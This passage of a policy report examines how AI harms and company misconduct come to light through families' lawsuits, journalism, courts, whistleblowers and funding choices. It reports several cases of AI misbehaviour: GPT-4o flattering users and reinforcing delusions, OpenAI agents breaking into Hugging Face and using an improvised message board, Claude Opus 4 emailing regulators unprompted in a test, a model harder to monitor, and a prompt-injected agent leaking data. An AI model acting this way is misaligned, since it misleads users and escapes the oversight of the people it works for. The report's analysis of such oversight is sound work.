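A parent without that access has to ask the company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself after using Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters. Garcia testified that the company had called his last messages confidential trade secrets and withheld them from her, according to Futurism's *Safety Last*. Ars Technica's *After child's trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration* reports that a company spokesperson said Garcia had never been denied access to the logs. Character.AI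 and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. A settlement can compensate a family, but it ends the court process that might have made the company's records public.

### What OpenAI had known

OpenAI's software scores messages for signs of self-harm. The Raines' lawyers say it flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the last photograph he sent, which showed how he intended to die, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

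These figures show that the software could detect much of what Adam was writing about, but they don't show that anyone at OpenAI read his messages. The lawyers filed the figures before they could compel OpenAI to hand over its records, so they may have calculated them by running the family's copy of the chats through OpenAI's moderation tool. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account and debated what to do.

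OpenAI interpreted the same logs differently. In a court filing that November, it said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). The family's complaint supports the second point, quoting him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Each side quotes the passages that help its case. The logs are good evidence of what the chatbot said, but they can't establish whether he would have lived without it.

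By October 2025 the family's lawyers were accusing OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than recklessness. *News Alert* (2025), their summary of an amended complaint, cites OpenAI's policy documents as evidence that the company twice weakened its suicide safeguards before Adam's death to keep people using ChatGPT. A family can discover from a phone that a chatbot behaved badly, but it needs company documents to argue that someone chose to allow it.

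OpenAI could also measure the problem across all its users. Mengesha and colleagues used the statistics it published that October to estimate that about 60% of the default model's responses to people seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% in the rest of the year. The largest improvement came with GPT-5, which OpenAI released before the Raines sued, so the lawsuit did not cause that improvement. A family that found one of these conversations could not know how common they were until OpenAI published its figures.

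### When ChatGPT flattered everyone

ChatGPT's excessive flattery in April 2025 became public much faster. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the model was praising them insincerely, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

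The model flattered people and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the checks failed.

| Check before release | What OpenAI learned from it | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Results looked generally good | None of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery |
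| Safety tests | They did not stop the release | They mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | The ratings and usage data were not detailed enough to show the problem |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers |

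Some of OpenAI's own testers had therefore sensed the problem before the public did, although they did not identify it as flattery. OpenAI trusted the favourable figures over their unease, and it admits this was the wrong choice. It promised to test for flattery, to let poor behaviour block a release even when the numbers look good, and to offer some early versions to volunteers.

OpenAI had started to use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. Users in the trial approved of the result, but within days of the full release, users were complaining about it. This is probably because people enjoy a flattering answer when they rate it on its own, but notice the pattern once they have seen many such answers or compared theirs with other people's. If so, ratings are a poor substitute for complaints, because a rating only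 records whether somebody liked an answer.

Users noticed this failure quickly because the model changed overnight for hundreds of millions of people, who could compare answers. They had not noticed harm that developed more slowly. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with an earlier version of the same model. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, an online commentary written soon after the update, discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and notes that this had been going on for some time. A person who comes to rely on a chatbot over several months sees no sudden change, and may regard the chatbot as the only one who understands them.

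### What reporters add

A reporter may discover a case or amplify one that is already public. The first stories about the Raines' lawsuit did the latter, because the parents had found the conversations and their lawyers had filed them in court. Amplification still matters. OpenAI responded after the news broke, and Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the Senate hearing notes that the hearing followed a spate of articles about troubling chatbot conversations. Coverage may also prompt other parents to look through their children's phones.

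In August 2025, Reuters revealed what Meta allowed its chatbots to say. Its reporter had obtained an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out the rules for staff and contractors. Among other things, the rules permitted romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A senator announced an investigation the day after the story was published.

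Anyone could have posed as a child and recorded the chatbot's answers, but Meta could have called them a malfunction. The document ruled out that defence because it listed such answers as acceptable and showed that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Reuters' reporting depended on the document, which almost certainly came from someone with access to Meta's files. The newspaper reports about the Tumbler Ridge account also relied on insiders.

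Investigative journalism about AI companies mostly publicizes what somebody already knows. Reuters disclosed Meta's rules, but others knew about them first, and others noticed the Raine case and the flattery before reporters did. Such reporting is valuable when the person who knows is afraid to speak publicly, but a newsroom without such a source may have little information to work with.

Research on AI journalism can't yet show how often reporters discover cases themselves. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), three business students at George Washington University, examined reports in the AI Incident Database on events from 1996 to 2024. The database published their study, *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, on its blog. The students used software to represent each report's content as numbers, grouped the reports by topic and mapped them so that similar reports appeared close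 together.

In 2015 and 2016 the reports were few and mostly concerned robots, self-driving cars, and racism or sexism in search results. Coverage of robots then declined, and by 2019 reporters were writing more about systems that affect many people, such as software that predicts where crime will occur. ChatGPT and faked images became the main subjects in 2023. Self-driving cars remained prominent throughout.

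Chen and colleagues interpret the decline in robot stories as a shift in what journalists cared about. It could also mean that robots hurt fewer people, or that the database's contributors stopped submitting such stories. The students attribute a fall in the number of reports in 2022 to the way the database collected them, not to a drop in incidents. Collection methods could explain other changes in the database too. The study shows which subjects dominated the database in each period, but it does not trace who first noticed each incident.

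The number of articles about an incident is also a poor measure of press attention. It ranged from 1 to 58 in the data Richards and colleagues examined, but a single contributor had often submitted most of the articles about an incident. One prolific contributor told the researchers that they stopped adding articles when new ones offered nothing interesting or when they ran out of time. To find out what journalists discover, researchers would have to read the earliest story on each case and establish where the reporter got the story, as Dyck and colleagues did for corporate fraud.

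### What police, regulators and courts add

Most authorities learn of a problem from someone else's complaint. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that over the summer students had been sharing AI-generated nude images of female classmates. According to Richards and colleagues, the first recorded response was a letter from one parent urging other parents to demand more of the school. The police opened an investigation but could not recover any of the images, although students and staff had reportedly seen them in private group chats. Without the images, the police struggled to trace who had made them. The parents had more success politically, and the case became part of a national debate about new laws.

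New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, came closer to uncovering a problem himself. His state was suing Meta for failing to protect children on Facebook and Instagram. Each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and Torrez's office used this process to get messages between Meta employees. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* reports that the state made them public in January 2026. Safety staff had warned that the company's chatbot companions could have sexual conversations, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had approved letting minors use them.

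According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, the messages also indicate that Zuckerberg opposed explicit conversations with minors but rejected parental controls. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to turn the chatbots off. Meta's spokesman said the state had selected information that gave an inaccurate picture (IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*). A plaintiff does pick the messages that look worst, and only a trial or a reader with the complete set can put them in context.

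Legal discovery also revealed some of Meta's test results. Axios' *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness in the case, said the chatbots had broken Meta's own content rules almost two-thirds of the time in an internal exercise. The results were dated 6 June 2025, ten weeks before Reuters published the rules. Testers in such exercises try to provoke bad answers, so the figure does not measure how often children received them. But the case shows that a company can have measurements that outsiders learn about only through a court.

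Torrez's office was not the first to detect the problem here either, because Meta's staff had already raised the alarm internally, but it had the power to demand the evidence. Reuters had to wait for somebody to provide a document, whereas a court can order a company to hand over documents nobody was willing to leak. However, a state can use this power only once it has a case and some idea of what to ask for.

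Lawsuits can also make it look as though more authorities have discovered a problem than actually did. On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, claiming it had misled people about the safety of its products. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which the same lawyers had worked on. The states drew on statements by whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Many of their accusations resemble those that families had been making for more than a year. Anyone counting detections should therefore not treat the eight suits as eight independent discoveries.

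The suits may still produce new evidence. Florida sued OpenAI in June on similar grounds, so nine state courts may now consider whether the company has to disclose its files. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more private suits the same day, after a dozen earlier ones. In one of the new cases, the organization represents the family of a 15-year-old who died (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

Authorities are less reliable at discovering AI failures when they use the system themselves. A suspect wrongly matched by facial recognition, for example, can hardly count on the police to discover the mistake. Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in which one known organisation had built a system and another had used it. In 37% of them, the user was a government institution and the public suffered the harm, and a third of these involved the police. A few of the incident database's editors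 submitted many of the police cases, so the percentages may reflect their interests more than policing. In Chicago, a man spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge that relied on ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings. Prosecutors then dropped the case for lack of evidence. In Detroit, the police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

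### Harm that nobody reports

All these routes begin with a person who notices something and connects it with an AI system. Many people never make that connection. A job applicant whom software rejects without explanation, for example, can complain only about the rejection. Richards and colleagues distinguish users from people who meet an AI system only because they wanted something else, such as a job. In incidents involving the second group, the developer was unknown in 32% of cases and an outside supplier in another 25%. These figures cover only incidents that somebody connected with AI.

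Some families did not choose the product either. A couple in North Carolina are suing Google over conversations their 13-year-old daughter had with its chatbot, Gemini, on her school-issued laptop (Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*). A parent may not expect a child to be talking to a chatbot about suicide on a school laptop.

Other harm cannot be seen in any single case. Hospitals used software to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A patient whose sepsis the software missed would see only that a doctor had diagnosed it late. Independent research revealed that the software's error rate was much higher than its maker had advertised. The maker's spokesperson responded that hospitals could adapt the software to their own practice.

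Richards and colleagues found tentative signs that companies respond more substantially when organisations complain than when individuals do. Microsoft launched an investigation within a month when its AI harmed an organisation, but after its chatbot Tay posted racist and sexist messages at the public in 2016, a vice president published a blog post. Two cases prove little, but the pattern is plausible because organisations have lawyers and press offices, which most people lack.

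Language and location also affect which cases are recorded, since the AI Incident Database takes almost all its reports from English-language media. If a family finds the same conversations on a phone in a country where few journalists cover technology, the case may never enter an international record. Families in the United States can also find lawyers who specialise in suing AI companies, and most countries have no such lawyers.

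Few incidents are recorded even for chatbots and self-harm in the United States, a subject that has attracted much attention. Mengesha and colleagues found only 12 matching entries for 2025 in the AI Incident Database. Six described individual people, three described safety tests, and three summarised wider patterns. Two of the summaries, one of them based on OpenAI's own statistics, accounted for nearly all the harm the researchers counted in those entries. The researchers conclude that where harm is this private or thinly spread, governments need surveys and data from the companies, because they will miss most of it if they wait for victims to come forward.

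## Employees and whistleblowers

A government survey could find people harmed by a chatbot, but it would not reveal that the developer had skipped a safety test. Usually only the developer's staff know that, and they may lose their jobs and savings if they disclose it.

### What only insiders can see

In July 2024 the Washington Post, citing people familiar with the work, reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Even if outside testers had found a flaw in the released model, they could not have known from it how little time OpenAI had spent on its own tests.

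Insiders can also compare a company's public safety claims with its internal results. Meta's staff knew from an internal exercise how often the company's chatbots had broken its rules, but the public learned this only because New Mexico was already suing Meta.

Outsiders would find it even harder to detect a developer misusing its own model. Suppose managers used an unreleased model to break into a rival's network, or secretly trained a public one to favour the company's political interests. In the first case, customers would see nothing and outside testers would not have access to the model. In the second, users might notice a slant but could not tell whether anyone had intended it. The company's logs would contain evidence, but the employees who search them work for the same managers.

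### From noticing a problem to being believed

Legal protection helps whistleblowers only if they recognise that a problem is serious enough to report. When OpenAI's on-call staff learned in June 2026 that agents were using an improvised message board, they advised that the test did not need to stop. They seem to have misjudged the danger.

An employee who discovers a problem needs someone to tell. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for its staff in 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* If senior managers caused the problem, the employee needs a way to reach the board or a public authority instead, and may not know which authority deals with AI.

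Speaking out can also cost employees money. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Even without such an agreement, employees who own shares lose money if their report damages the company.

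Finally, somebody has to believe the employee. Documents help a great deal, as they did when Reuters reported on Meta's chatbot rules, but copying them usually breaks company policy and gives the employer a reason to dismiss the employee. The employer can also attack the employee's character. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal is retaliation.

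A company may still struggle to keep a secret if many people know it. If each of *n* employees has the same chance *p* of reporting a problem, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that each person reports | If 3 people know | If 12 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 31% |
| 10% | 27% | 72% |
| 25% | 58% | 97% |

By this formula, a modest rise in each person's willingness to speak up makes a large difference. But employees do not decide independently. They work under the same contracts and hear about the same dismissals, so one frightening example can silence all of them. Each may also assume that somebody else will act. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated the Tumbler Ridge account in 2025, and none is known to have gone to the police before the attack.

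### Hidden facts and general warnings

Journalists use "whistleblower" both for someone who reveals a hidden fact and for someone who warns that AI is dangerous. A warning may be correct and important, but it doesn't reveal a particular case that someone could investigate, such as a skipped test.

The best-known warning is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter that Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in June 2024. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, but they revealed no specific incident. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because they protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks the employees feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and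 to let staff report anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in 2024 and criticised the company for underinvesting in that work, as Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York City Council in October 2026 that AI companies were "being extremely reckless given the stakes". He also warned the council that companies do not know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals nobody assigned, as Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026) reports.

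The table sorts the main public examples.

| Date | What insiders did | What the public learned | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Kokotajlo refused OpenAI's exit agreement | Leavers had to promise silence or risk their shares | Hidden fact |
| May 2024 | Leike resigned from OpenAI | He thought the company neglected safety work | General warning |
| June 2024 | Thirteen people signed the Right to Warn letter | They feared AI's risks and felt unable to discuss them | General warning |
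| July 2024 | People familiar with OpenAI's tests spoke to the Washington Post | OpenAI had compressed its testing of GPT-4o | Hidden fact |
| August 2025 | Someone passed Meta's chatbot rules to Reuters | Meta had permitted romantic conversations with children | Hidden fact |
| February 2026 | Insiders spoke to the Wall Street Journal | OpenAI had flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker months earlier | Hidden fact |
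| July 2026 | More than a thousand AI company staff signed a letter | They wanted slower development of the most advanced AI | General warning |
| September 2026 | Someone spoke to The Information | OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor | Hidden fact |
| September 2026 | Insiders spoke to Reuters | OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks | Hidden fact |
| October 2026 | Coxon testified in New York | He thought companies could not control their models | General warning |

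Most of the general warnings came from people who gave their names, while nearly all the hidden facts came from anonymous people through a journalist. The exception is Kokotajlo, who had already left. We would expect this pattern if people fear punishment. Revealing a hidden fact breaks a confidence, which a general warning need not do, and the source may be one of only a few colleagues who knew it.

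Few of these insiders were the first to detect the problem. In the Tumbler Ridge and wiki cases, for example, they revealed what OpenAI had known and decided, which no outsider could see. The list leaves out anyone who persuaded a manager to fix a problem or reported it confidentially to a regulator, so it cannot show how often employees speak up or succeed.

Some employees may be staying silent because of their contracts. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that employees at Google DeepMind in London are increasingly frustrated by legally binding limits on what they may say.

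### A survey of AI workers

In a survey that Movchan Agency published on its blog, 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking felt professionally risky (Mousicos, 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*). For 54%, this had happened more than once. Alarmed headlines in October 2026 said that 82% had stayed silent about safety, although the survey also covered concerns about capability and accuracy.

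The 82% would therefore include someone who once let a colleague exaggerate a product's accuracy, and someone who kept quiet in a meeting but spoke to a manager afterwards. So the figure does not show that 82% had concealed a danger. Readers would also need to know how many people the agency asked, what jobs they did and how it found them before applying the figure to AI workers in general. Of those surveyed, 72% would support a pause in advancing AI's capabilities, which may mean that worried people were more likely to take part.

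Of the people asked why they had stayed silent, 42% said they feared the industry would blacklist them and 40% said they feared losing shares. A law against dismissal does little to address either fear. Even if it gets someone their job back, it cannot easily make a rival company hire them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had also been METR's technical contact for its study of the agents. Wang had co-led a programme that set out the evidence for whether models were safe.

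OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no details. *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the company's public reply on 9 October, which said it had acted after "a thorough investigation".

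The researchers had published their account the day before, in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their explanations differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and only verbally, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The letter argues that the company was still writing its policies during the investigation and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
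- Balesni was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models possible to monitor. He says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang says the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she says its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. Messages from both accounts appeared in one inbox, she opened a sensitive one by accident, and she told the executive within minutes.

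All three also deny giving The Information the story about Astra. They say the leak undermined their effort to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor.

OpenAI disputes their interpretation. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns (NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

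Neither account can be checked without the messages and policies in question. The researchers have given more detail, but they chose which details to give. OpenAI may have good grounds for not publishing personnel records, but those would not prevent it from giving the three researchers its reasons in writing. The researchers said it had not done so.

The dispute resembles one from 2024, when OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He said the company's objections included his conversations with outsiders about AI policy, which he insisted were normal there. A commentary from the time, *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, argues that a rule against discussing non-confidential safety matters with outside colleagues would be worse than an unjustified dismissal.

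This case matters for detection because outside evaluators need help from insiders. It is not a typical whistleblower case, since none of the three researchers claims to have reported a hidden crime. METR had to rely on somebody at OpenAI to tell it whether its set of transcripts was complete. An employee who now fears that a frank answer could lead to dismissal will probably say less, whether or not OpenAI's reasons were sound. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help both sides, because OpenAI could enforce them without frightening staff who follow them.

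Koch and two co-authors take the researchers' side in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026). All three help AI whistleblowers or have worked at a leading AI company. They stress that OpenAI acted two days after signing a White House commitment to work with independent evaluators. The timing is awkward for the company but is weak evidence of a motive.

### Whom the law protects

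Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom.

| Law or bill | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of advanced AI developers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
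| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and shareholders | Violations of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The company or a public authority, and the public in some circumstances |
| The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Employees working on AI; a version attached to a defence bill adds contractors | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | The company or the government |

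SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high, but it matters less than it first appears because employees can report violations of the law without showing a danger on that scale. For example, the law bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so a safety researcher can report such a statement even if no disaster is expected.

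SB 53's restriction to certain jobs may matter more. Its special protection doesn't cover an accountant or a contractor who comes across a concealed test result. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation to the authorities, but not one who reports a danger that breaks no law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

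SB 53 also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and to tell them each month what has happened to their report. The monthly updates address a common reason people give up on a report, which is that nobody seems to be acting on it.

The European directive protects far more people, and it makes the employer prove that a dismissal was not retaliation. People can go to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the directive protects reports of illegal conduct, so an employee worried about a danger has to connect it to a duty in the AI Act. The directive also does not apply in Britain, where many of Google DeepMind's staff work. British law protects workers who report a danger to health or safety, and a contract cannot override that protection.

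The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report dangers that break no law. It would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed them when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They say it is unclear whether current federal law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned a government agency. SB 53 might not have helped either, because a break-in at one company would probably fall short of its definition of a catastrophe.

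None of the three measures clearly protects an employee who talks to a private evaluator such as METR, because the evaluator is neither a public authority nor the employee's manager. Companies now promise evaluators much more access, so employees will have many more conversations with them that could later become grounds for dismissal.

### Rewards, secrecy and false alarms

Fraud cases suggest that large rewards bring employees forward, but SB 53, the European directive and Grassley's bill offer none. Copying the False Claims Act, which pays employees a share of what the government recovers, would be difficult. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, and a 30% share of that would be $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had risked. But the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum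 fine would be $300 million, and even a 15% share would be $45 million.

A reward that depends on a fine is also paid late, and only if the company broke a rule. An employee who warns early enough to prevent a disaster might earn nothing, and might have earned more by waiting for the violation to grow. A fixed payment for useful information would avoid this, but somebody would have to judge what was useful. Compensation for lost shares would more directly address the fear that many surveyed workers mentioned.

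Companies also have legitimate secrets. An employee who publishes a model's answers to prove that it can help make a biological weapon creates a new danger, and leaking user conversations harms the people who wrote them. These risks are good reasons to send sensitive evidence to an authority that can store it securely, but they do not justify banning staff from mentioning a problem at all. A confidentiality agreement could protect model designs and user data while expressly allowing reports to regulators.

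Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may see an alarming test result without knowing that a colleague has already fixed the cause. A mistaken report does little harm if an expert checks it in private, but much more if it first appears in a newspaper. Laws usually protect anyone who reasonably believed their report was true, because most people would say nothing if they had to be certain. The authority receiving reports therefore needs staff who can tell a serious report from a mistaken one.

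### AI systems that report misconduct

AI agents increasingly work with a company's code, messages and test results, so they may come across evidence of misconduct. They also have no shares or career to protect. Some people therefore propose that AI systems should report serious wrongdoing by the companies that use them.

Some AI models have already tried to report wrongdoing themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic described tests in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional drug company, with access to email and instructions to act boldly. When it found evidence that the company had falsified clinical-trial data, it tried to email regulators without asking anyone. Anthropic had not intended to build this behaviour.

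The most obvious objection to letting AI agents report wrongdoing is that most of their reports could be false, just as most of a classifier's flags are false when the misuse it looks for is rare. An agent often sees only a few documents and cannot easily ask a colleague what they mean. Someone could also plant forged emails to make a rival company's agent accuse that company.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because a hospital or law firm could hardly use an assistant that might send its files to the police. Developers are also trying to stop agents from taking drastic action on their own judgement, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An agent that emails a regulator without permission may have a better motive, but it is also acting outside its instructions, and its developer may not be able to tell in advance whether its judgement will be good.

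Anthropic accepted much of this argument in its January 2026 guidelines for Claude. It said that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle, but told Claude to rule out doing so without authorisation for now. Its reasons were that Claude's judgement was not yet good enough and that society had no system for handling such reports. Claude could still raise concerns with the people it worked for or refuse to continue.

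A more modest proposal would let agents report only to a designated person, such as a board member or an independent auditor, and require them to attach the documents that prompted the report. A human would then investigate before anyone outside heard of it. This would reduce the harm from false reports and keep clients' files private, but the company would still control the agents. Managers involved in misconduct could instruct or train them to ignore it. An auditor could check for this by planting evidence of invented misconduct, though an agent that recognised the test might report the invented case and fail to report a real one.

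## Where oversight money and effort should go

Funders who want more AI problems found should ask where another dollar would uncover the most cases that nobody else would have found. Dividing the money according to who found past problems would be a mistake. On the corporate fraud figures, it would give employees about a sixth of the money and the SEC a fifteenth, but a channel's past share depends on the money, access and legal duties it had at the time. For example, auditors' share of externally exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24% once they had new duties and had watched a competitor collapse.

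### What extra effort would find

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a case can come out in three ways. The developer has a 60% chance of detecting it and telling someone who can act. Outsiders have a 20% chance, and employees acting on their own have a 10% chance. If these chances are independent, the case stays hidden only if all three fail:

chance that the case comes out = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) = 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.712

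Improving one channel helps only in cases that the other two would have missed. Raising the developer's detection rate by five percentage points adds 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036 to the overall chance of detection. The same increase for staff adds only 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.016, because the developer would have caught most of the extra cases anyway.

If the developer conceals the case, its monitoring contributes nothing, however good it is. The chance that the case comes out falls to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28, and raising the staff's chance of revealing it by five percentage points now adds 0.04.

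| Who gets five more points | Added chance if the developer reports the case | Added chance if the developer conceals it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.036 | 0 |
| Outsiders | 0.018 | 0.045 |
| Staff | 0.016 | 0.040 |

Funders rarely know in advance which cases a developer would conceal. With these numbers, adding five points for staff would uncover more cases than adding five points for the developer if the developer would conceal more than a third of all cases. For outsiders, the threshold is about 29%.

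Five points may also cost far more in one channel than in another. Even if the developer concealed nothing, staff would be the better investment if each point cost less than 44% as much for them as for the developer. A public funder should also consider what others would fund anyway. Developers already pay for monitoring that protects their business, but they have no commercial reason to pay for their critics' research or their whistleblowers' lawyers.

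### When channels find the same cases

The formula assumes that whether one channel finds a case has no bearing on whether another does. In practice, some cases are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. Suppose the developer reports 60 of 100 cases and outsiders find 20:

| Where outsiders look | Outsiders' cases that the developer also reports | New cases from outsiders | Total |
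|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the developer finds everything | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Independently of the developer | 12 | 8 | 68 |
| Only where the developer finds nothing | 0 | 20 | 80 |

Outsiders find 20 cases in every row, but their work adds no cases in the first row and 20 in the last. Funders should therefore pay them to look where the developer has no logs, as with downloadable models, or doesn't want to look. Another team testing a popular chatbot with a familiar list of forbidden questions will mostly repeat the developer's own tests.

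Channels can also fail together. A company that hides a case may both frighten its staff and restrict its testers. If that cuts outsiders' chance of exposing the case from 20% to 10% and employees' chance from 10% to 2%, the overall chance that it comes out falls from 28% to 12%.

But one discovery can lead to others, as happened with the Hugging Face break-in. The formula leaves out this effect, so it undervalues money spent on spreading warnings.

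### Customer misuse

Developers should do most of the work to find misuse by their customers, and should pay for it, because they have access to the conversations and usually benefit from catching the culprit. Public money is better spent on checking how much misuse developers miss.

If one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, independent reviewers who read a random sample of 100,000 would find about 100 cases. If the developer had flagged 60 of those, its true detection rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. At one minute per conversation and $60 an hour, the review would cost $100,000.

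If a kind of misuse occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the same sample would contain only about one case of it. The most dangerous kinds may be this rare. To measure how well developers detect rare misuse, vetted testers could open ordinary accounts, imitate it and count how often the developer reacts. The testers would need a safe harbour, and the developer's monitoring staff should not know which accounts are theirs.

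### System failures

Investigators can rarely explain a failure without records. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a user's private information to a stranger after reading a web page that contains malicious instructions. The developer could screen what the agent reads more carefully, and the agent's access to such pages could be blocked. An activity log helps investigators find out which of these protections failed. Sidhu and colleagues would also keep records of who approved changes and how staff passed on concerns, since the cause may be a management decision.

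A year would be a reasonable minimum for keeping the logs of agents that a developer runs for its own training and testing. Anthropic found its fourth break-in in August 2026, in transcripts from January. A company that deleted its records after 90 days, as many organisations do with network logs, would have missed it. The agent logs should contain few customers' conversations, so the privacy objection to keeping them is weaker than it is for chat logs.

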